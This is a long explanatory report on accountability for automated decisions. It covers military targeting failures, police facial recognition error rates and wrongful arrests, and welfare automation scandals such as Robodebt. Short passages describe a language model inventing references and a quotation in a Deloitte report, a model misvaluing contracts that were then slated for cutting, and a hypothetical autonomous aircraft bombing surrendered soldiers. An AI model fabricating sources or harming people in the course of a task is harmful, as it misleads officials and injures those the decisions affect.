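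In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but fewer independent staff now check the plans and results. The cut came as the Pentagon was trying to buy drones much faster. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The command is meant to start operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by DefenseScoop.

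Testers can also miss problems because they concentrate on the machine. Hawley found that testers in the 2006 Patriot test treated the operators' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover. The army had also trained the test crews poorly, which made the results hard to interpret. When the army then asked to field the software, it mostly ignored the human errors the test had revealed. An independent office is most useful here, because a programme short of time and money has little incentive to report that its crews need months more training.

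Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions separately requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews, including for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Lavender and Maven do not fire anything, so a state may decide that such targeting software is not a weapon and needs no review. The elements adopted in Geneva might bring some of this software under review, but they are not binding.

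A system can also change after a lawyer approves it. The review of a targeting tool might have been sound when the tool's records were new, but become worthless as buildings recorded as offices turned into schools. Armed forces would need to review the data regularly as well as the software.

### Which property failed

The remedies below all existed, at least in simple form, when the failures occurred. The entries on Lavender and Minab assume the reporting is accurate.

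| Case | What failed | Known remedy | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Limits on what the system could classify as a missile | Criteria based on Iraqi missiles; a working data link | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Control over the halt | Separate commands for "ready" and "fire" | Probably |
| Lavender, 2023–24 | Human review | Minimum review times; planted errors; checking the raw intelligence | Some mistaken identities, but not civilian deaths that commanders had accepted |
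| Ukrainian drones | Corrigibility in the last seconds | Optical fibre | It preserves control where a cable is practical |
| Minab, 2026 | Traceability of the data, and human review | Showing each record's age; requiring a recent image | Probably |

Missing explanations played a smaller part than the attention to explainability might suggest. The Patriot crew could easily have understood the computer's reasoning, which was that the Tornado was descending like a missile and had not answered the identification signal. They needed a reason to doubt that this was enough, but their training had given them reason to trust the computer. In the experiments on automation bias, too, people who understood a model did not necessarily catch its mistakes.

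The cases differ most in what outsiders can find out. The RAF's board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, and the US Army shared its evidence openly. Britain published a summary of the causes within 14 months. According to Shalev, the UN's investigators wrote to the US government three times about Minab and received no reply. Better logging would not have changed the lack of a reply, because the Pentagon already has the records it would need to answer the investigators.

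## What has happened in facial recognition and police surveillance?

Outsiders can check some police uses of face matching much more easily than military targeting. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the place, match threshold and number of false alerts for every live deployment. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested several algorithms that police use. In London, live alerts are now rarely wrong. The worst known mistakes happened when officers searched photo databases and then arrested someone who merely resembled a suspect.

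### How a face becomes a match

Besides using live cameras, police run retrospective searches, which compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs. Both work in much the same way:

1. Software finds a face in the image, then rotates and scales it to a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the face into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
3. The software calculates a similarity score between this vector and the vector of each stored photograph.
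4. It reports a match if the score reaches the threshold.

A common score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In a simplified example with vectors of three numbers, a passer-by's face gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two watchlist photographs give (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarity scores are 0.96 and 0.48, so a threshold of 0.64 produces an alert for the first photograph only. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the faces belong to the same person, and different suppliers' scores are not comparable.

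During training, the algorithm adjusts the network until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people do not. Engineers do not program the network to measure noses or jaws, and a single number in the vector usually has no meaning that a person could name. The only explanation available from the system is therefore that two vectors are close. A saliency map might highlight the eyes, but an officer needs to know how often pictures of different people score this high, which only testing can establish.

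The risk of a false match grows with the number of photographs the software searches. If each comparison has a small chance p of a false match, a search of N photographs has a chance of roughly Np of producing one. A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

### How many alerts are wrong

If 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, a system that finds nine of the ten and wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000 will produce nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. More than half of the alerts are then wrong, although the system correctly ignores 99.99 per cent of strangers. If 100 of the people were on the watchlist, the same system would produce 90 correct alerts and still only about ten false ones.

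London's results are far better than those in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists deployments up to 16 October, totalling about 295 deployments, 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. The threshold was 0.64 throughout, and most watchlists held 17,000 to 18,700 images. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, about one for every 270,000 faces. They recorded about 50 others as true but unconfirmed and left about a dozen unclassified. Even if all of those were false, fewer than 3 per cent of alerts would have been wrong. According to South West Londoner, 87.5 per cent of alerts were wrong in 2020.

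The results improve because false matches are much rarer than in the example and people on the watchlist are more common, with about 60 apparently correct alerts per 100,000 faces. The log cannot show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 on a trial on London's railways and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests. A deployment is not useful if few wanted people walk past the cameras, even if its false alert rate is low.

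### What police gain and what critics dispute

The Metropolitan Police defends live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The technology led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, and one was of a man wanted since 2015.

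The force also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, for six months. According to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, they scanned 470,000 faces, produced one false alert and led to 173 arrests. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime. Police had chosen Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and crime in such places may fall anyway. A comparison with similar areas without cameras would help show whether the cameras made a difference. The Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

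Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, calls the technology mass surveillance and objects that most people flagged by it were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the watchlist because they were under court orders. Officers stopped one of them, a convicted stalker, and found that he had broken his order by hiding his browsing history. He went to prison. That is a real benefit, but a watchlist for checking on people is broader than a list of fugitives. Neither side's figures can show whether catching people on the watchlist justifies scanning millions of others.

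Eight of the ten people who set off false alerts in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The claim about significance is hard to accept without knowing how many of the passers-by were black. Even if 40 per cent were, about three times the share in London's population, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be only about 1 per cent. The watchlist may be part of the reason. False matches usually pair people of the same ethnicity and sex, so a list with many black people will produce more false alerts for black passers-by even if the algorithm treats every group alike.

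### What the laboratories found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest tests of facial recognition. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In searches of American police photographs, black women had the highest rates, although a few algorithms showed no detectable difference. In its continuing tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3 per cent of searches for people who are not in the database return a false match. At that threshold, the best algorithms miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people who are in the database, even when it holds more than a million good photographs.

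British tests are closer to street conditions. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on video of 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past police cameras ten times among ordinary crowds. The rates below are for a watchlist of 18,000 images and were scaled down from a test with 180,000.

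| Threshold | People on the watchlist found | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the software meets this on average but not for black women, so the laboratory judged it not equitable at that setting. It judged the software equitable at 55, a setting some forces have used, because the differences were not statistically significant. But that judgment was based on seven false alerts from three people, which is enough to reveal only the largest differences.

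The laboratory's figures also imply that one woman set off five of those seven alerts in about ten walks. The average of 1 in 5,700 therefore understates the risk for someone who resembles a person on the watchlist. Most people will never set off a false alert, but a lookalike who passes a fixed camera on the way to work could do so repeatedly.

The Met uses different software, from the Japanese company NEC. In an earlier test by the laboratory, its false alerts showed no significant demographic variation at thresholds of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research centre. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported a significant imbalance against black people at 0.58 and 0.56. The Met's threshold is 0.64, but a small reduction, to 0.58, could bring the imbalance back.

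### The database that returned too many suspects

British forces also search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested its search software, made by Cognitec, on a smaller set of 180,000 images. When a person was in the set, the top result was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problem was what happened when the person was not there. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of such searches that returned a false match was:

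- 0.04 per cent for white people;
- 4.0 per cent for Asian people;
- 5.5 per cent for black people;
- 9.9 per cent for black women.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but it reduced the share of people correctly found from 99.0 to 91.9 per cent. For black people, the share fell to 86.9 per cent.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A longer list can help an investigator who checks every name, but it harms the people wrongly on it, who in this case were disproportionately black or Asian.

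Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia, which showed no significant demographic variation in the laboratory's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Forces can start using a new algorithm in 2027.

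### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a watch theft he had not committed, and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search using a blurry still from the shop's camera had returned his expired driving licence photograph, ranked ninth among the candidates. Police put the photograph in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft picked Williams.

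The lineup added little independent evidence because it mostly repeated the search. The software had picked out a face that resembled the thief's, and the contractor then chose the face in the lineup that most resembled the thief's.

Detroit already had a rule that a match was only a lead. It did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police accused her of a carjacking in 2023, because a lineup had again followed the match. The city settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules:

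- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- Before they put a matched person in a lineup, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used face matching to obtain an arrest warrant.

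A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement requires officers to look for evidence the algorithm could not have influenced, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or a car seen at the scene. It does not require a better algorithm or a fuller explanation of a match.

Other departments have repeated the mistake. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota before bank records showed that she had been at home. These two cases bring the known American total to at least ten. The true number may be higher, because police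 do not always tell defendants that they used facial recognition.

Britain has no reliable count either. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert from live facial recognition. But in 2024 its officers held Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. He has challenged the force in court. The Home Secretary has asked the police inspectorate to look for wrongful arrests that followed retrospective searches, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

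### From the Bridges judgment to a new law

The leading British judgment concerns Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police probably scanned twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful for three reasons. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, and it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

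The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court understood this, but held that the secrecy did not release the force from its duty to check. It also held that having an officer review each match was not enough. The court did not ban the technology, and it accepted that the interference with Bridges's own privacy had been proportionate.

For six years after that, police relied on general powers, data protection law and their own policies. In November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use face matching only when they believe wanted people may be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that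 broke the rules.

These proposals address much of the Bridges judgment, but they are not yet law, and by mid-November the government had still not laid the bill before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the proposals but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. A numerical limit on the false alert rate in any demographic group would make the bias test much easier to enforce.

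### Immigration officers with a phone

American immigration officers have used face matching with fewer safeguards. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets an officer photograph someone in the street and search a collection of about 200 million images. According to an internal document the site obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

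Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE had told his staff that it treated a match as a "definitive" finding of someone's status, and that an officer could trust the match over a birth certificate. This is almost the opposite of the Detroit rule. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for the same woman. The Department of Homeland Security said the app was lawful and its matching threshold was deliberately high. A high threshold makes errors rarer, but it does not help a misidentified citizen whose documents the officer disregards.

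Britain's Home Office has also set out plans to use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group representing EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). This could happen even when the face match is correct, if the record wrongly lists the person as having no right to stay.

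### Finding out and getting off the list

People usually learn of a live match only if an officer stops them. Four of the ten people with false alerts in the Met's 2025 report were never stopped, so they probably do not know they were flagged. A retrospective search is even less visible, because someone can appear on a list of candidates for a crime in another city without ever learning that they were listed.

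In Britain, anyone can ask a police force what data it holds about them, request a correction and complain to the regulator. The force can withhold an answer that would harm an investigation. This is reasonable when the person is a fugitive, but it leaves an innocent person unable to tell whether there is anything to correct. People who have not been convicted can also ask police to delete their custody photographs, although police can refuse in some cases.

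The Met compiles a new watchlist for each deployment and deletes it afterwards, so removing a name from one day's list would achieve little unless someone also corrected the police record it came from. The proposed law could require forces to check that corrections reach every database that supplies a watchlist.

Americans have no comparable general right, and most challenges come only after prosecutors bring charges. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, was entitled to details of the software that had identified him, including its error rates. Such information comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it lets a lawyer argue about how often the software matches two different people, which the similarity score alone does not show.

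None of these procedures helps people who are flagged because they look like someone on a watchlist, since their own records may be correct and they may not be on any list. The Met immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who do not match, which protects their privacy but also means that the system cannot recognise and ignore someone it has wrongly flagged before. Storing innocent people's faces to spare them further stops would create another surveillance database. A force could instead raise the match threshold for the watchlist photograph that caused the false alert, or replace that photograph with a clearer one, without keeping the lookalike's face.

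## What has happened in benefits, tax and other public decisions?

When a benefits office wrongly decides that someone owes it money, that person usually finds out, because the office demands repayment. Hundreds of thousands of people in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan received false or inflated demands, mostly in the 2010s. The software ranged from a program that did simple division to a trained model whose scores its users could not interpret.

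### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. By law, benefits such as Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients declared themselves. The tax office had earnings figures from employers, but often only a total for the year.

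A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described how the scheme compared the two. According to its overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints, the software:

1. took the employer's total for a period, often the whole tax year;
2. asked the recipient to explain any difference from the declared earnings;
3. divided the total evenly among the fortnights if the recipient did not reply, did not explain the difference or simply confirmed the total;
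4. recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded the difference, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

Take an invented woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims Newstart for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. At the rates in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*, a single person without children received $538.80 a fortnight in late 2017 (all sums here are in Australian dollars). The first $104 of income made no difference, the next $150 reduced the benefit by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything above that reduced it by 60 cents. If those rates applied all year, the calculation would be:

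| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on Newstart | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction for income from $104 to $254 | $0 | $75.00 |
| Reduction for income above $254 | $0 | $447.60 |
| Benefit due | $538.80 | $16.20 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $6,793.80 |

With the penalty, she would get a bill for $7,473.18 and owe nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, reported in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and around 5 per cent of those on Newstart had a stable income over the year.

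For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records only to decide whom to investigate. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and its officers investigated the 20,000 most suspicious, asking employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, it planned about 783,000 cases for 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence, according to a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government (Glenn, 2017, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*). Some recipients needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

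The department also knew that many people would not reply, since only about 40 per cent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. It still left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, to push people towards the website. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through it.

### A simple rule that nobody stopped

The software divided a person's pay for the year by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Any clerk could have explained this rule, but the debt notices left it out. Glenn describes Mr S, a casual security guard who confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct. He did not know that the software would average it, and he received a bill for $3,777.43. After he supplied more detail, the debt fell to zero.

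An explanation might have saved Mr S, but it would not have been enough for Ms H, who knew what was wrong. The software had spread her pay from one job across a whole year, although she had left in November 2010. She sent bank statements and a contract, but an officer mistakenly concluded that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded $5,874.53. The department took three and a half months from its first letter to reduce the debt to zero. Its files already contained proof of her leaving date, which staff had confirmed with the employer in December 2010.

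Officials also had repeated warnings that averaging was unlawful:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law.
- In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.
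- In August 2018, an outside law firm concluded in a draft that the department could not determine benefits this way. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.
- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on them two months later.

Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, kept cancelling debts because averaged income did not prove that recipients owed the money. The department corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. It did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily cite them. When one recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department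 recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

The Ombudsman's investigation did not stop the scheme either. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This showed little more than that the software followed its rules, and the report did not question whether those rules were lawful. The Royal Commission later found that the report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Glenn also found that the department had never modelled how many debts were overstated, and suggested testing a sizeable sample.

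Officials had also misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had done so intentionally, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not admit key statements from its investigation.

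### What Robodebt cost

The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million.

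The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was lawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The agreement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt demand contributed to the death of someone close to them. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026.

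Robodebt's total cost has passed $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. People with larger claims will wait until mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* puts the number due compensation at about 125,000, far fewer than the government billed. One reason is that people had to register, so those who missed or ignored another official letter went without compensation.

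### Systems that hid their reasons

In the Netherlands, many people who applied for childcare benefits could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see from the model why a score was high. Parents who asked for their files received pages with much of the text blacked out.

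The penalties came from a separate, much simpler rule. If parents could not prove a small part of their childcare costs, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Explaining the scores would have exposed the use of nationality but would not have reduced the bills. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

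The District Court of The Hague had already ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch risk-scoring system, violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. SyRI let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and benefits records, to find people who might be committing fraud. The state did not tell people when SyRI had flagged them, and it kept the model secret, arguing that people could otherwise learn to evade it. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but it could not check the state's assurances about how SyRI worked without details of the model.

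Rotterdam also scored people for fraud risk. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), a poor command of Dutch counted against them, and seeming shy to a social worker could too. The people scored did not know whether they were on the resulting list, or why.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. From October 2013, its system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged earnings, in this case across the weeks of a quarter. It sent people multiple-choice questions, often to online accounts they no longer used, and treated no reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute.

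The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015 and then reviewed them. In the first 22,427 cases it checked, 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. Its fuller review covered cases with and without human involvement:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the table does not prove that they halved the error rate. Even with their involvement, the agency wrongly accused almost 10,000 people.

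### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its welfare office wanted to use a model called Smart Check to select new applications for closer investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, the city tested it for bias before the pilot, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city also consulted outside experts and a council representing benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

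Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. In its basic form, such a model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve that the office can print and read, so an official can see exactly how much each input added to an applicant's score. This is close to what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

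The first version was biased against migrants and men. The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. For example, an office using a common form of this method might have 1,000 past investigations, 400 of migrants and 600 of other people. If investigators found problems in 200 of the migrants' cases (50 per cent) and 180 of the others (30 per cent), the office would count each of the 200 as 0.76 of a case and each of the 180 as 1.27 cases, and adjust the cases without problems to match. Both groups would then appear to have problems 38 per cent of the time, which gives the model less basis for treating migrant status, or anything correlated with it, as a warning sign.

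Balancing old cases by reweighting them does not guarantee equal error rates among new applicants, and correcting one imbalance can create another. The model showed bias against women when the city piloted it on real applications in 2023, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city dropped the system after finding it neither fair nor effective enough.

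Making the model readable did not prevent this failure, because bias is a pattern across many applicants and nobody can see it in one person's score. The pilot revealed the bias, and the city acted on the result. Australia's government, by contrast, launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating its own pilots.

### Correcting one decision, then all the others

A welfare office needs a process for correcting decisions as well as an accurate model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern this process. It called for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and published rules that independent experts can examine. It also recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to.

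Each step depends on information that the software must store from the start:

| Step | What the office must do | What the software must store |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reach the person before acting | The address used, when the person last confirmed it, and whether the message arrived |
| Reasons | Show the calculation | Every figure and its source, such as "declared", "employer confirmed" or "averaged" |
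| Review | Let someone change the result | The old result, the new evidence, and who changed what |
| Suspension | Stop collecting during a dispute | A "disputed" mark that blocks deductions and debt collectors |
| Mass correction | Find everyone the same fault affected | The rule or model version behind each decision, and every sum collected |

A reviewer also needs the power to gather evidence. Ms H could not get payslips because her former employer had changed hands several times, but the department could legally demand records from employers and banks. The office also should not treat silence as agreement, because failing to answer a letter sent to an old address is not evidence of what someone earned.

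The "disputed" mark also has to reach outside contractors. Glenn describes how a debt collector contacted Ms B even though she had asked for a reassessment and been given more time. Her debt later fell from $1,441.64 to $267.51.

Australia's department avoided mass correction for years. When a tribunal finds a rule unlawful, the office that applied it should search for every decision that used the rule. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing significant first-level decisions and setting up a system to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. The search is easy if every averaged figure is labelled "averaged". The office must then separate people who never paid from those who did, and recalculate any debts that other evidence supports. The 2026 settlement sorts claimants in much this way.

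A trained model makes the search harder because there may be no single faulty rule to look for. Suppose the invented welfare office discovers that its fraud model handled shared bank accounts badly. It can run a corrected model on 50,000 stored files and list everyone whose score falls from 0.80 or more to below that threshold. At a millisecond per file, this takes less than a minute. Staff must still reopen the cases, since an investigation that began with a bad score may have found real undeclared income. If the office kept only the scores, it cannot make the list.

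Offices should check a random sample of decisions rather than wait for appeals to reveal a fault, because people who appeal are a small and unusual group. If 40 of 200 sampled debts are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 15 and 26 per cent. The office should decide before launch what error rate would halt collection, while nobody yet has savings targets or a reputation to protect.

### Language models in public offices

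The clearest measured benefits of language models in government come from tasks that do not decide individual cases. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Errors matter less in this kind of work than in a benefit decision, which one misread payslip can change, because a few misfiled comments would hardly affect the overall summary.

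Evidence about general office work is less clear. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 20,000 British civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In its own trial, the Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot helped with some writing tasks but did not find robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

Errors are more serious when officials use a model to decide what to cut. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the first few pages of each contract and valued more than 1,000 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said that employees reviewed the recommendations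 before it cancelled anything.

Later that year, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on software that automates penalties for jobseekers. The firm had used a language model, and the report contained references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from the court case that had helped end Robodebt. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the government published the report, which allowed him to look up the references. A claimant can check a refusal letter in the same way only if it identifies the law and the records behind the decision.

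AI agents need an additional safeguard because they can change records as well as write about them. If the hypothetical welfare office lets an agent update claimants' files, the software should store the old and new values of every entry it changes, along with the instruction that led to the change. The office could then find and reverse every change that followed from a faulty instruction, including those in the files of people who never complained.

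## Who is responsible for the outcome, and whose orders should the system accept?

An office that stores old values can undo an agent's mistake, but the people harmed by the mistake may also want someone to answer for it. Some philosophers argue that once a machine learns for itself, it may not be fair to blame anyone for its mistakes.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary objects. Users can learn from an operating manual how a device will behave, which gives them control of it and makes them responsible for what they do with it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

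Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, then collides with a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. A machine that learns by trial and error will also inevitably make some errors.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, the two papers give this argument:

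1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control over what caused it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine has that foresight and control.
3. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone.
5. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the people it kills.
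6. An army may therefore not use such weapons.

Matthias concludes only that law and morality must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow makes the claims about punishment and war. He thinks that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame.

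### What a commander can foresee

The claim that a commander cannot foresee the system's errors is the easiest to dispute. A commander cannot know which image a classifier will get wrong, but may know how often it makes mistakes. Suppose tests show that a munition hits a civilian vehicle in 2 per cent of attacks on a busy road, and a commander launches 50. The chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is about 64 per cent. Like a driver who speeds past a school, the commander has chosen to take a risk without knowing who might be hit.

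Matthias rejects this use of statistics because a low error rate does not rule out a particular error. That sets the standard too high. People regularly blame each other for recklessness, which requires knowing about a danger but not exactly what will happen.

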